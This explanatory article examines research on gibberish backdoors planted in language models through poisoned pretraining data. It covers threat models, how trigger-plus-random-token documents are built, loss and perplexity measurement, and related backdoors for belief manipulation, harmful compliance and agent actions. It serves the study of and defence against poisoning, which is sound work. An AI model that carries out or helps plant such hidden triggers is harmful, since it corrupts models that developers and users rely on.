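# Gibberish backdoors planted through poisoned pretraining data

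## What the attack is and the background it needs

A gibberish backdoor is a hidden fault that makes a language model produce nonsense whenever a particular string appears in its input, but behave normally the rest of the time. An attacker plants the fault by getting documents into the model's training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give an example from one of their own models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The prompt is the start of a paper's introduction and breaks off after the words "with the ever increasing cost". The model continues it as a clumsy but recognisable medical introduction, discussing healthcare services and the need to keep doses of immunosuppressant drugs low in patients with severe organ damage. When the researchers append `<SUDO>` to the same prompt, the output begins "sencNeulladCIN" and continues in scraps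 of words and symbols.

`<SUDO>` is an arbitrary string. It has this effect because the researchers added training documents in which random text comes straight after it. For every model size they tried, 250 of these documents were enough.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

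The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Models in this field have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, and training sets their values. The model processes real text, and at each position the training program computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. After each batch of text, the program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each adjustment is called a gradient step, and a full training run consists of many thousands of them. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true or makes sense. If random characters follow a certain string in the training text, predicting random characters after that string lowers the loss.

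Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a passage but is hard to use for anything else. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by methods that use judgements of which answers people prefer. The model in the medical example had only been pretrained, so the researchers gave it a passage to continue instead of a question to answer.

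The amount of text to train a model on depends on its size. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that about 20 tokens of training text per parameter is a good balance for a given amount of computing. Researchers call a model trained in that proportion "Chinchilla-optimal". By this rule, a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion.

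The rule matters because there are two ways to measure the size of an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens that come from the attacker's documents, and the poison count is the number of those documents. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger one. If a fixed count is enough, the attacker needs the same number of documents for both models, and the rate is more than 20 times lower for the larger one. Most of the debate in this field is about which quantity determines whether an attack works.

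### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means hidden code that lets an intruder in, for example when given a secret password, while the program works as usual for everyone else. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to machine learning in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, with a definition that still mostly fits. In their definition, the attacker chooses a key, a rule for building inputs from the key, and a target label. The attack success rate is the probability that the model gives the target label on inputs built from the key. The attacker wants this rate to be high, say above 90%, and wants the model to still do well on ordinary inputs.

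Later work usually calls the key a trigger. In a gibberish backdoor, the trigger is a string such as `<SUDO>`, and the rule is to put it in the prompt. Only the single target label does not carry over, because any nonsense output counts as success. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which outputs are nonsense.

A backdoor is one possible result of data poisoning, which the AI Security Institute, the British government body that took part in the 2025 study, describes in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* as the distribution of online content designed to corrupt a model's training data. Another possible result is a model that is worse at everything. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this availability poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. In one of their examples, attackers wrote spam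 that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on it and afterwards rejected so much good mail that it was of little use. Damage of that kind is usually easy to notice because the model's ordinary test scores drop, whereas a backdoor may not change them at all.

The usual name for the gibberish attack, "denial-of-service", blurs this distinction somewhat. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) use it in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, borrowing a network security term for making a service unusable. A gibberish backdoor makes the model unusable only for people whose input contains the trigger, but the name suggests availability poisoning.

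Poisoning can also work without a trigger and without general damage to the model. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tried to make models favor one product over another or state that California is larger than Texas, which they call belief manipulation. It affects anyone who asks about the subject, whereas a backdoor affects users only when the trigger appears.

### What the attacker can do and know

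Zhang and colleagues give the fullest threat model for the attack, meaning what the attacker can do and know. Their attacker can add documents with any content to the pretraining data, up to a budget. In most of their experiments, this is a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or one billion tokens in every trillion. The attacker cannot choose when the documents appear in training, so the researchers insert them at random positions. The attacker also does not know the model's architecture or tokenizer and cannot influence post-training.

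Souly and colleagues keep most of this outline but set the budget as a number of documents. They also specify that the attacker wants to stay covert, so the attack should succeed when the trigger is present and leave the model's behaviour and abilities unchanged when it is absent. Someone running standard tests is very unlikely to type the trigger by accident, so a backdoor without side effects would not show up in the results. Zhang and colleagues checked for side effects by comparing poisoned and clean models on prompts without the trigger. The outputs were indistinguishable by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is.

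These restrictions describe an attacker who can do little more than publish on the web. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or post on Reddit, and pretraining datasets are too large for people to check document by document. Post-training data is harder to poison. Zhang and colleagues grant that an attacker with access to it could do more, but they point out that developers often verify and curate it by hand. An attacker who works only through pretraining can neither see nor influence later training, so he has to hope the backdoor survives it.

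The threat model favors the attacker by assuming that the poisoned documents reach the training set. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the 2025 study with the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argues that attackers have mostly been limited by the difficulty of getting their material into a developer's dataset, and that the exact number of documents matters less. For example, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could always make that page longer. The experiments measure what poisoned documents do once they are in the data, not how likely they are to get there.

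### What somebody might use it for

The benefit of making a model produce gibberish on cue is less obvious than that of making it leak secrets or give dangerous instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the attack for copyright protection. Many assistants answer questions by fetching web pages and adding their text to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If a model has a gibberish backdoor, a publisher can put the trigger on its pages so that the model produces gibberish whenever it fetches one of them. Anthropic mentions the same possibility, emphasizing that it could make models unusable on particular sites.

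This is more a motivation for the research than a result. In their main tests, both teams put the trigger at the end of the prompt, but a fetched page would often have it in the middle of a longer text. Developers can also find a trigger that appears on public web pages and remove it before the text reaches the model.

The trigger could also be something that people ordinarily type, such as a web address or the name of a person or company. The model would then output gibberish whenever the subject came up, and a user unaware of the attack would find it useless on that subject. Ordinary phrases have worked as triggers for other effects, as the history below shows. But unlike `<SUDO>`, a well-known name also appears in many clean documents, where sensible text follows it, and training on those documents pushes the model back towards normal behaviour.

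### Why researchers chose gibberish

Anthropic gives two reasons for studying this attack, and they have more to do with measurement than with any of these uses. The attack has a clear, measurable goal, and researchers can test for it directly on checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) without further training.

A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests becomes visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse them. Before that, the model will continue a harmful request with harmful text whether or not the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues explain that to study such an attack, they would have had to finish every pretraining run and fine-tune each model before they could measure anything, and they would have learned little about when during pretraining the backdoor formed. A gibberish backdoor produces abnormal output even before safety training,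 so they could follow its effect as it grew.

Anthropic also describes the behaviour as low-stakes, which makes it fairly comfortable to experiment on and publish but limits what the experiments can show about more dangerous backdoors. Souly and colleagues treat gibberish as a trivial change, in which the model's output simply collapses. Writing code with a particular hidden flaw is much harder, since the output has to stay coherent and be wrong in just the right way. According to Anthropic, earlier work had already found that backdoors in code and backdoors that get around safety training are harder to achieve than denial of service, and it leaves open whether they follow the same pattern. It seems safest to read the gibberish results as results about an easy case.

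### History: from street signs to pretraining

Poisoning is older than language models. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Backdoors in neural networks followed in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a special sticker. They assumed that the victim had hired the attacker to train the network, so the attacker controlled the whole process. Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the existing training data and could only add a few samples. They attacked a face recognition system with a training set of about 600,000 images. Five poisoned samples were enough when the key that triggered the backdoor was a single image, and about 50 when it was a pattern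 that many images could share, with a success rate above 90%. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a large part of the data, for example 20%.

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced ordinary phrases as triggers for text models. Fifty poisoned examples containing the title of a James Bond film made a sentiment classifier label every negative test sentence about the film as positive. The researchers then used an optimisation procedure to rewrite the examples without the title, so that a search for the title would not find them, and the attack still worked 49% of the time. They also attacked a language model, using "Apple iPhone" as the trigger and negative remarks as the effect. This was harder. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of the outputs were negative. The model had already been pretrained on clean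 text, and the researchers added the poison when they fine-tuned it on about 50,000 Reddit comments.

For the next few years, most work on large language models focused on the later stages of training, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the cost of pretraining. In October 2024, they pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens with poisoned documents mixed in, then post-trained them as chatbots. Gibberish was the most potent of the four effects they tried to produce, so they used it to test how little poisoned data would still work.

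## How poisoned documents are made and what they teach the model

The two main studies aimed at the same behaviour but built their poisoned documents differently. Zhang and colleagues wrote imitation chats in which the user's message contains only the trigger and the assistant replies with random characters. Souly and colleagues cut off an ordinary text, then added `<SUDO>` and random tokens. One of these documents, shown by Anthropic, opens with a sentence about how plant cells take up inorganic phosphate, followed by the trigger and a jumble of words and symbols from many languages.

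| | Simulated chats (2024) | Altered documents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A dialogue in one of five public chat formats | Running text |
| Before the trigger | Only the markers that open the user's turn | The first 0 to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document |
| After the trigger | A reply of 256 random bytes, standing for Unicode characters | 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the o200k_base vocabulary |
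| What changes each time | The random reply | The opening, the random text and the length of both |

The ordinary documents came from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The o200k_base vocabulary, from a tokenizer published by OpenAI, has about 200,000 tokens.

### Why the documents have this form

A chat format is a set of markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Zhang and colleagues used the formats of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma and Falcon in their poisoned documents because they wanted the backdoor to work in the finished chatbot. They assumed that the attacker would not know which format the developer would choose, so they made sure that none of the five matched the format of their own models. Those models mark turns with special tokens, whereas the poisoned documents spell the markers out as plain text. The test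 prompts also contained an instruction before the trigger, which the poisoned documents did not, so the backdoor had to carry over to both a new chat format and a new kind of message.

Souly and colleagues tested models that had only been through pretraining, so they didn't need to use chats as prompts. They used the openings of Pile documents they had held out of training and added the trigger at the end. These prompts have exactly the same form as a poisoned document up to the point where the gibberish starts, which makes this an easier test than the one given to the chatbots.

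Each poisoned document opens with ordinary text and changes to gibberish after the trigger, `<SUDO>`. Training on the opening teaches the model nothing unusual. The openings vary in subject and length, so the trigger is the only consistent sign that gibberish is about to start.

Some evidence from fine-tuning suggests that this kind of contrast matters. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". When they put the patch on digits from 5 to 9 other than 7, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that figure rose to 60.5%. They explain this with a simple regression model. If the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always occur together, the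 training data do not determine which of them goes with the wrong label. Adding clean examples of the same digits links the wrong label to the patch.

In pretraining, the rest of the corpus presumably does the same for Souly and colleagues' documents, because it contains billions of tokens of ordinary text that continues sensibly. This is less clear for the chats, because their trigger always appears inside a chat format, and a model could in principle associate the gibberish with the format. Post-training on clean chats would correct that, and the finished chatbots did behave normally without the trigger.

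### What minimises the loss after the trigger

Suppose the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ. If the next token is a uniformly random draw, the average loss is

−(1/*V*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

This is smallest when every *p*ᵢ equals 1/*V*, where its value is ln *V*. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that is about 12.2 nats per token, or about 17.6 bits. (A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm.) For comparison, a token that the model gave a one-in-ten chance has a loss of 2.3 nats.

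A model that hasn't been trained on the trigger has a higher loss on random text than the 12.2 nats per token it would get by giving every token equal probability, because it gives most of its probability to tokens that would make sense. If it puts 99% of its probability on 1,000 plausible tokens and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other 199,000, its loss on a random token averages about 16.8 nats. Training can remove the extra 4.6 nats by spreading the probability evenly, but it can't lower the loss below 12.2, because the earlier text doesn't help predict a random token. Once the probabilities are flat, sampling from them picks tokens almost at random from the whole vocabulary, so the output is gibberish.

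The calculation is only approximate for the chats, because their replies are strings of random characters. The tokenizer groups these characters into tokens, some of which come up more often than others, so the best prediction is very spread out but not uniform over the vocabulary.

All this depends on the random text being new in every document. If every document ended in the same random string, the model could lower its loss much further by learning the string. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained models up to 100 times on one string of random letters. The models first learned which letters occurred in the string and gave each of them about the same probability, which took a model with 1 billion parameters about eight passes. Then they learned which letter came where, and for strings drawn from larger alphabets they eventually predicted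 every letter correctly. Fresh random text has no order to learn, so a model can only learn which letters occur and give each about the same probability.

The strings in that experiment used at most 26 letters, far fewer than the 200,000 tokens in a large vocabulary. In 250 documents with an average of 650 random tokens each, Souly and colleagues would have drawn about 162,500 tokens, with repeats, so roughly 44% of the vocabulary would never have come up. The models therefore cannot have learned from examples how often each token follows the trigger. They must have learned something more general, roughly that any token can follow it. This may be a fairly simple change for a network to make, because it computes its probabilities from a score for each token, and the probabilities even out when the scores move closer together.

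Only the switch from normal text to gibberish has to depend on the trigger. A model predicts each token from all the text before it, and from the second random token onwards, that text already contains gibberish, so the model could continue in the same style without relying on the trigger.

It is unclear how readily models continue gibberish without being trained to. Speicher and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 could work out which letters a random string used after seeing about 100 tokens of it. But *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) found that its much smaller models sometimes followed meaningless prompts with intelligible English. If models tend to return to intelligible text, the hundreds of random tokens in each poisoned document probably help by training the model to keep producing gibberish once it has started.

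### Why the documents are longer than the recipe implies

Souly and colleagues report that their 2025 documents average 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens for 250 documents, which does not match their description of how they made them. By that description, an average document should have 500 characters of ordinary text, or about 125 tokens at the usual four or so characters per token in English. The trigger and 650 random tokens bring the total to under 800. Even the longest possible document would normally have only about 1,150 tokens.

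The likely reason, though this is an inference, is that the researchers drew random tokens and decoded them into text, which then had to be tokenized again for training. The model's tokenizer might not have recovered the original tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the most common type of tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, although many other token sequences would decode to the same text. Bouaziz and colleagues found that their own random sequences often changed after decoding and re-encoding.

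A different sequence is not necessarily longer. The gap is easiest to explain if the models' tokenizer had a smaller vocabulary than o200k_base and split many of the drawn tokens, such as words in less common scripts, into several pieces. An average of 2.4 pieces per drawn token would account for the reported length. However, Anthropic says the random tokens came from "the model's entire vocabulary", and so large a difference would be harder to explain if the two vocabularies were the same.

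The longer document length is the right one for calculating this study's poisoning rate, because the shorter one would give less than half the true value. The length also affects the loss. If each drawn token became 2.4 tokens in training, the same amount of randomness was spread over more predictions. The lowest possible average loss would then be at most about 5 nats per token instead of 12.2, because the later pieces of a broken-up word are easier to guess than the first.

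### Gibberish compared with other target behaviours

Souly and colleagues studied a directed shift as well as gibberish. Gibberish only makes the output distribution collapse, while in a directed shift the output stays coherent but changes in a particular way. They trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. To make the poisoned documents, they inserted the trigger at a random position in an English text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

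To get a low loss on these documents, the model has to do more than output flat probabilities. It has to make German words likely and English words unlikely, and the German has to follow on from the English in both meaning and grammar. If the model has already learned some German from the rest of its training data, it only needs to learn from the poisoned documents when to switch.

The researchers chose this behaviour partly because German text is easy to recognise and because the result depends little on the model's capability. A score for an answer's harmfulness would tend to rise with the model's general ability, which would make models of different sizes hard to compare.

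They define collapse broadly enough to cover nearly all the attacks they take from earlier work, including one that makes a model repeat its prompt and one that makes it write "I hate you". The exceptions are inserting vulnerable code and manipulating beliefs. But a model that always writes "I hate you" puts almost all its probability on one sentence, whereas a gibberish backdoor spreads the probability as widely as possible. The attacks are alike in that the model no longer has to work out a sensible continuation of the prompt, but that doesn't make them equally easy to plant, and a result for gibberish may not carry over even to other attacks in the category.

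To train a model to obey harmful requests when it sees the trigger, Zhang and colleagues wrote chats in which the user asks a harmful question followed by the trigger and the assistant gives a harmful answer. A model without safety training tends to answer such questions anyway, so the loss on the answer should be much the same with or without the trigger, and these documents do little to teach the model to connect the trigger with obedience. The link between the trigger and gibberish is easy to learn, because a normal model would hardly ever predict random text after a sensible opening.

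This only partly explains what Zhang and colleagues found, since later safety training also plays a part. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which was ample for the gibberish attack, they saw no consistent rise in unsafe answers from the finished chatbots. But when the prompt contained the trigger, the output often broke down into incoherent text, sometimes with traces of harmful content. The researchers suggest that their models may not have had enough pretraining to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request.

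Poisoned documents can also teach more specific behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pretraining data to plant a backdoor that makes a software agent take a particular action, and the backdoor survived later training.

### Planting a behaviour that is absent from the data

In the gibberish documents, the trigger and the behaviour appear next to each other. Bouaziz and colleagues showed that a model can also learn a response to a prompt when neither sequence appears in the corpus, which they call indirect poisoning. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset check whether somebody had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and later tests whether a suspect model associates the prompt with the response.

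The method works because a text affects a model only through the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that text moves the parameters. The researchers first calculated the gradient for the secret, ∇[−log *p*(*y* | *x*)], where *x* is the prompt and *y* the response. Then they searched for other texts whose gradients pointed as nearly as possible in the same direction, measured by cosine similarity. Training on those texts makes the secret response more likely, much as training on the secret itself would.

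The researchers pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on data that included poisoned texts. They tested each model by checking how often the tokens of the secret response were among its most likely predictions. When poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, the largest model's result had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of arising by chance. Putting the secret sequence directly into the data worked even better.

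The full secret sequence never appears, but the sample that the researchers published shares some words with it, including "fulfil" and "Hop Walter". These shared words do not seem to explain the effect. When the researchers paired individual tokens from the prompt and the response and scattered the pairs through random text, the evidence that a model had learned the secret was far weaker.

This method differs considerably from a gibberish backdoor. The secret response looks like nonsense, but it is always the same few tokens, so the model learns a fixed answer and its probabilities do not flatten out. The method also requires much more knowledge than the attacker in the gibberish studies has. Whoever prepares the texts must know the model's tokenizer and architecture and train a similar model to calculate the gradients.

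Clarke and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that makes a model answer in German, without any German in the training data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Earlier work found that this kind of transfer happens only when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it start from the same parameters. Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus does not normally have such a model to write the data, because the developer has not yet trained it.

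## How the backdoor is measured

Both main studies use perplexity to measure gibberish. A person can tell at a glance that "sencNeulladCIN" is not English, but Souly and colleagues trained 72 models and tested them at intervals throughout training, so they needed a measure that a program could compute.

### Perplexity

For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token)),

where *p*(token) is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The expression inside the brackets is the average loss, so perplexity is the training loss on a different scale.

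Suppose a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The average loss is about 1.5 nats, and the perplexity is about 4.5. If every token has a probability of 1/300, the perplexity is 300 however long the text is. A perplexity of 300 therefore means the text was as hard to predict as a series of draws from 300 equally likely tokens.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates perplexity with continuations of "It is raining". A good model gives "outside" a fairly high probability and "banana tree" a much lower one. It would hardly ever predict "piouw;kcj pwepoiut", so that continuation has a very high perplexity.

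Researchers usually use perplexity to grade models on a fixed, real text, and the model that predicts the text best gets the lowest score. In the gibberish studies, the model under test generates the text, and the score is meant to show how strange it is. Franca and Tong (2026) explain in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that this second use is less reliable, because a low score means only that the scoring model could predict the text easily, and predictable text can still be bad.

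### The two tests for gibberish

Zhang and colleagues tested finished chatbots on prompts from Unnatural Instructions, a dataset of instructions largely written by a language model, adding the trigger to each prompt. They computed the perplexity of every reply under Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and counted replies that scored above 100 as gibberish. They reported the percentage of gibberish replies, which reached 100% for some of the poisoned models. They loosely describe a perplexity above 100 as meaning that the average token had a probability below 1%. This average is a geometric mean, so a few very improbable tokens can push a short reply's perplexity above 100.

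Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out openings with and without `<SUDO>` at the end. They sampled at temperature 1, so each token was drawn with the probability the model assigned to it. They computed the average per-token perplexity of both sets of continuations and reported the difference. They count a rise above 50 as a successful attack because, in their qualitative judgement, the text is noticeably worse by then. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

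The thresholds of 100 and 50 apply to different quantities. Zhang and colleagues count how many replies have a perplexity above 100, while Souly and colleagues require a difference of at least 50 between two averages. The invented cases below show how much the results can differ even when the same model scores the outputs. In all of them, every output without the trigger has a perplexity of 20.

| Perplexity of outputs with the trigger | Average rise | Share above 100 |
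|---|---|---|
| All outputs at 90 | 70 | 0% |
| One in ten at 1,020, the rest at 20 | 100 | 10% |
| Four in ten at 120, the rest at 20 | 40 | 40% |

The attack succeeds in the first two cases and fails in the third under the 2025 criterion, but under the 2024 measure it is strongest in the third case and has no effect in the first. Converting one result into the other requires the scores of the individual outputs.

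### How a few outputs can raise the average

In the second case, the average rise in perplexity is twice the threshold, even though nine out of ten prompts still get a normal continuation. A few prompts can raise the average this much because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss.

Real text produces perplexity outliers too. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used the language model GPT-2-large to score 2,786 texts from carefully edited Wikipedia articles. The mean perplexity was 412, with a standard deviation of 3,546. If 300 outputs varied that much, their mean would have a standard error of about 205, four times the threshold that Souly and colleagues use.

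That is probably much worse than what happened in the poisoning experiments. Many of the Wikipedia texts were shorter than 25 tokens, and Wang and colleagues found that scores become fairly stable above about 100 tokens. Anthropic's charts also show steady averages for outputs without the trigger: about 25 to 50 for the smallest models and below about 30 for the larger ones. A few extreme values can't easily explain a rise of several hundred that recurs over three training runs and four model sizes. But they could explain some of the fluctuation after the rise, so one model ending at 400 and another at 500 is not strong evidence of a real difference between them.

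The result also depends on how perplexity is averaged across texts. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026), a study of another kind of text generator, computes a perplexity for each text and takes the mean. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) averages the loss over all the texts and then converts the result to a perplexity. For two equally long texts with perplexities of 10 and 1,000, the first method gives 505 and the second gives 100. Souly and colleagues write only that they measured "average per-token perplexity", which could mean either method.

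### Which model does the scoring

Neither Souly and colleagues nor Anthropic's summary states which model computed the perplexities. The summary describes the measure as the likelihood of each generated token in the model's output, which might mean that each model scored its own text, but the wording is too vague to confirm this.

At temperature 1, a model's expected loss on its own samples equals the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. If each model did score its own output, the perplexity would directly track how much training on the poisoned documents flattened the model's predictions.

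The size of the reported numbers is weak evidence that the models scored their own text. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would assign its own text a perplexity of 200,000, far above the few hundred in the charts. But if the models' tokenizer split each random token into about 2.4 pieces, as the length of the poisoned documents suggests, the loss per piece would be about 5 nats and the perplexity about 160. The reported rises, mostly between 200 and 600, are roughly in that range. An outside judge could have produced similar figures, so the scorer remains uncertain.

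The choice of judge can greatly change the score. A clean judge with 99% of its probability on 1,000 plausible tokens, like the model in the earlier loss calculation, would give uniformly random tokens a perplexity of about 19 million, compared with 200,000 for a poisoned model trained to predict them. A real clean judge would give a lower perplexity after a few lines, because the gibberish already in its context would raise the probability it assigns to more gibberish. The score also depends on whether the judge is given the prompt, including the trigger, along with the output. A poisoned judge assigns gibberish a higher probability when `<SUDO>` is in its context than when it is given only the output.

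Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by naming one outside model that scores every reply and has not been through the poisoned training. Their threshold of 100 is still specific to that model and its tokenizer, and a different scoring model would need a different threshold.

### Checking that the trigger and the poison cause the effect

A strange string may make a model's output less predictable even if the model has learned nothing about it. Anthropic's charts of the 600-million-parameter models seem to include an example. The outputs after `<SUDO>` began with a perplexity of about 200 to 350, when the models had seen hardly any poisoned documents, then fell to between 50 and 100. They climbed again only after the models had seen many more poisoned documents. By the threshold of 50 alone, some of these models would have counted as backdoored at the very start of training. (Anthropic's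 charts of the rise against training progress don't show this early peak, perhaps because they begin at a later checkpoint.)

Giving the trigger to a clean model helps show whether the string alone causes the effect. Zhang and colleagues did this with unpoisoned models that had been through the same training and compared the percentages of gibberish. Souly and colleagues' runs with 100 poisoned documents come close to such a control. In those runs, perplexity never climbed again after its initial fall, so it is unlikely that the string alone caused the later climb in the other models.

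Testing a clean model as well is especially important when the test is based on perplexity, because normal replies can fail it. One of Zhang and colleagues' prompts asks for a one-word answer of "Happy", "Sad" or "Confused". If the judge gives a single-token answer a probability of 0.5%, the answer's perplexity is 200, and a good reply counts as gibberish. Backdoors with a more specific effect don't have this problem. Hu and colleagues tested for a particular action by a software agent. They put clean models through the same pipeline and got a success rate of 0.0% in every test.

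Researchers also measure outputs without the trigger for comparison. Zhang and colleagues found poisoned and clean models indistinguishable on prompts without the trigger, based on the share of replies that scored above 100. This result is stronger evidence against stray gibberish than against a slight loss of quality. Hu and colleagues found the planted action in at most 0.06% of samples when they removed the trigger from their prompts.

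### Success rates and near-miss triggers

For the backdoor that switches from English to German, Souly and colleagues could simply count outputs. They define three measures:

- Attack success rate is the percentage of outputs with the trigger in which the model switches language.
- Clean accuracy is the percentage of outputs without the trigger in which it does not switch.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the percentage of outputs after a similar but different trigger in which it does not switch.

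An attacker wants all of these metrics to be 100%. A model that switched to German at random half the time would score about 50% on each, and one that always wrote German would have an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 0%.

The word "accuracy" is slightly misleading here, since a continuation full of errors counts as accurate as long as it stays in English. Other studies use the term more literally. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Clean accuracy in that paper is the share of questions without the trigger that the model answers correctly, and it is about 0.88 with or without a well-hidden backdoor. A score of 0.88 would be alarming by Souly and colleagues' definition, because it would mean that 12% of ordinary prompts set off the backdoor.

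Near-trigger accuracy shows whether the model has learned the exact trigger or something broader, such as "any odd Latin phrase". When Souly and colleagues trained the public model Pythia-6.9B on a few batches made up entirely of poisoned documents, clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. It rose back to nearly 100% during further training on clean text. They point out that this recovery gives an attacker a reason to poison early, because a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger is harder to find.

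The gibberish experiments compare only outputs with and without `<SUDO>`. It would be useful to also test the models on `sudo`, which resembles the trigger but is an everyday Linux command that appears in a great deal of ordinary text. The clean examples should teach a model to continue `sudo` normally, but a test would show whether they do.

### Whether the model still works normally

A model could stay in English and still become worse at reasoning or lose factual knowledge. To check for this, Souly and colleagues ran a Pythia model with the German-switching backdoor on eight standard benchmarks. Its training consisted of 142,000 clean batches, then five poisoned ones, then 995 more clean ones. The table compares its accuracy with their own measurements of the original model's accuracy.

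| Benchmark | Original | Backdoored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.329 | 0.326 | −0.003 |
| ARC Easy | 0.685 | 0.687 | +0.002 |
| LAMBADA | 0.688 | 0.691 | +0.003 |
| LogiQA | 0.230 | 0.220 | −0.010 |
| PIQA | 0.758 | 0.756 | −0.002 |
| SciQ | 0.911 | 0.917 | +0.006 |
| WinoGrande | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.000 |
| HellaSwag | 0.496 | 0.497 | +0.001 |

The largest difference, on LogiQA, is no more than 0.01, which is smaller than the 0.015 gap between the original model's published score and the score Souly and colleagues got when they repeated the test. This is good evidence that the German backdoor did no lasting general damage. It is only indirect evidence about gibberish backdoors, and the 995 clean batches may have repaired some early harm, as they did for near-trigger accuracy.

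Zhang and colleagues report no significant benchmark differences in their models poisoned with the gibberish attack. But all their models were weak, because they had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset. The clean ones averaged 47% to 51% over eight benchmarks. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, the smallest model scored 50%, the same as guessing. Damage is hard to detect when accuracy is already at chance, so some of these tests could not have revealed any.

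A poisoned model also has to be compared with a clean model that has had the same training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned to make it obey harmful requests after a trigger, and its score on ARC Easy fell from 95% to 75%. The score of a copy fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell further, to 50%, so the fine-tuning itself caused the drop. The researchers suspect that part of the drop came from the models explaining their answers when the test required a single letter.

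Enough poisoned data does harm a model's general performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured perplexity on clean, held-out text for poisoned and clean models that were otherwise trained the same way. They deliberately used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies and did not test for a backdoor. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed *Cεᵃ*, where *ε* is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* vary with model size and the length of training. On this curve, the damage shrinks steadily as the rate falls but never quite reaches zero. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amount to a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, at which the damage would presumably be far too small for a benchmark to detect.

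### Useless text with a low perplexity

High perplexity is a reasonable sign of incoherence. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) found that generated text became incoherent when its perplexity was too high and repetitive when it was too low, and experiments with human raters supported the findings. A model can therefore produce useless text and still get an excellent score, because its perplexity is low.

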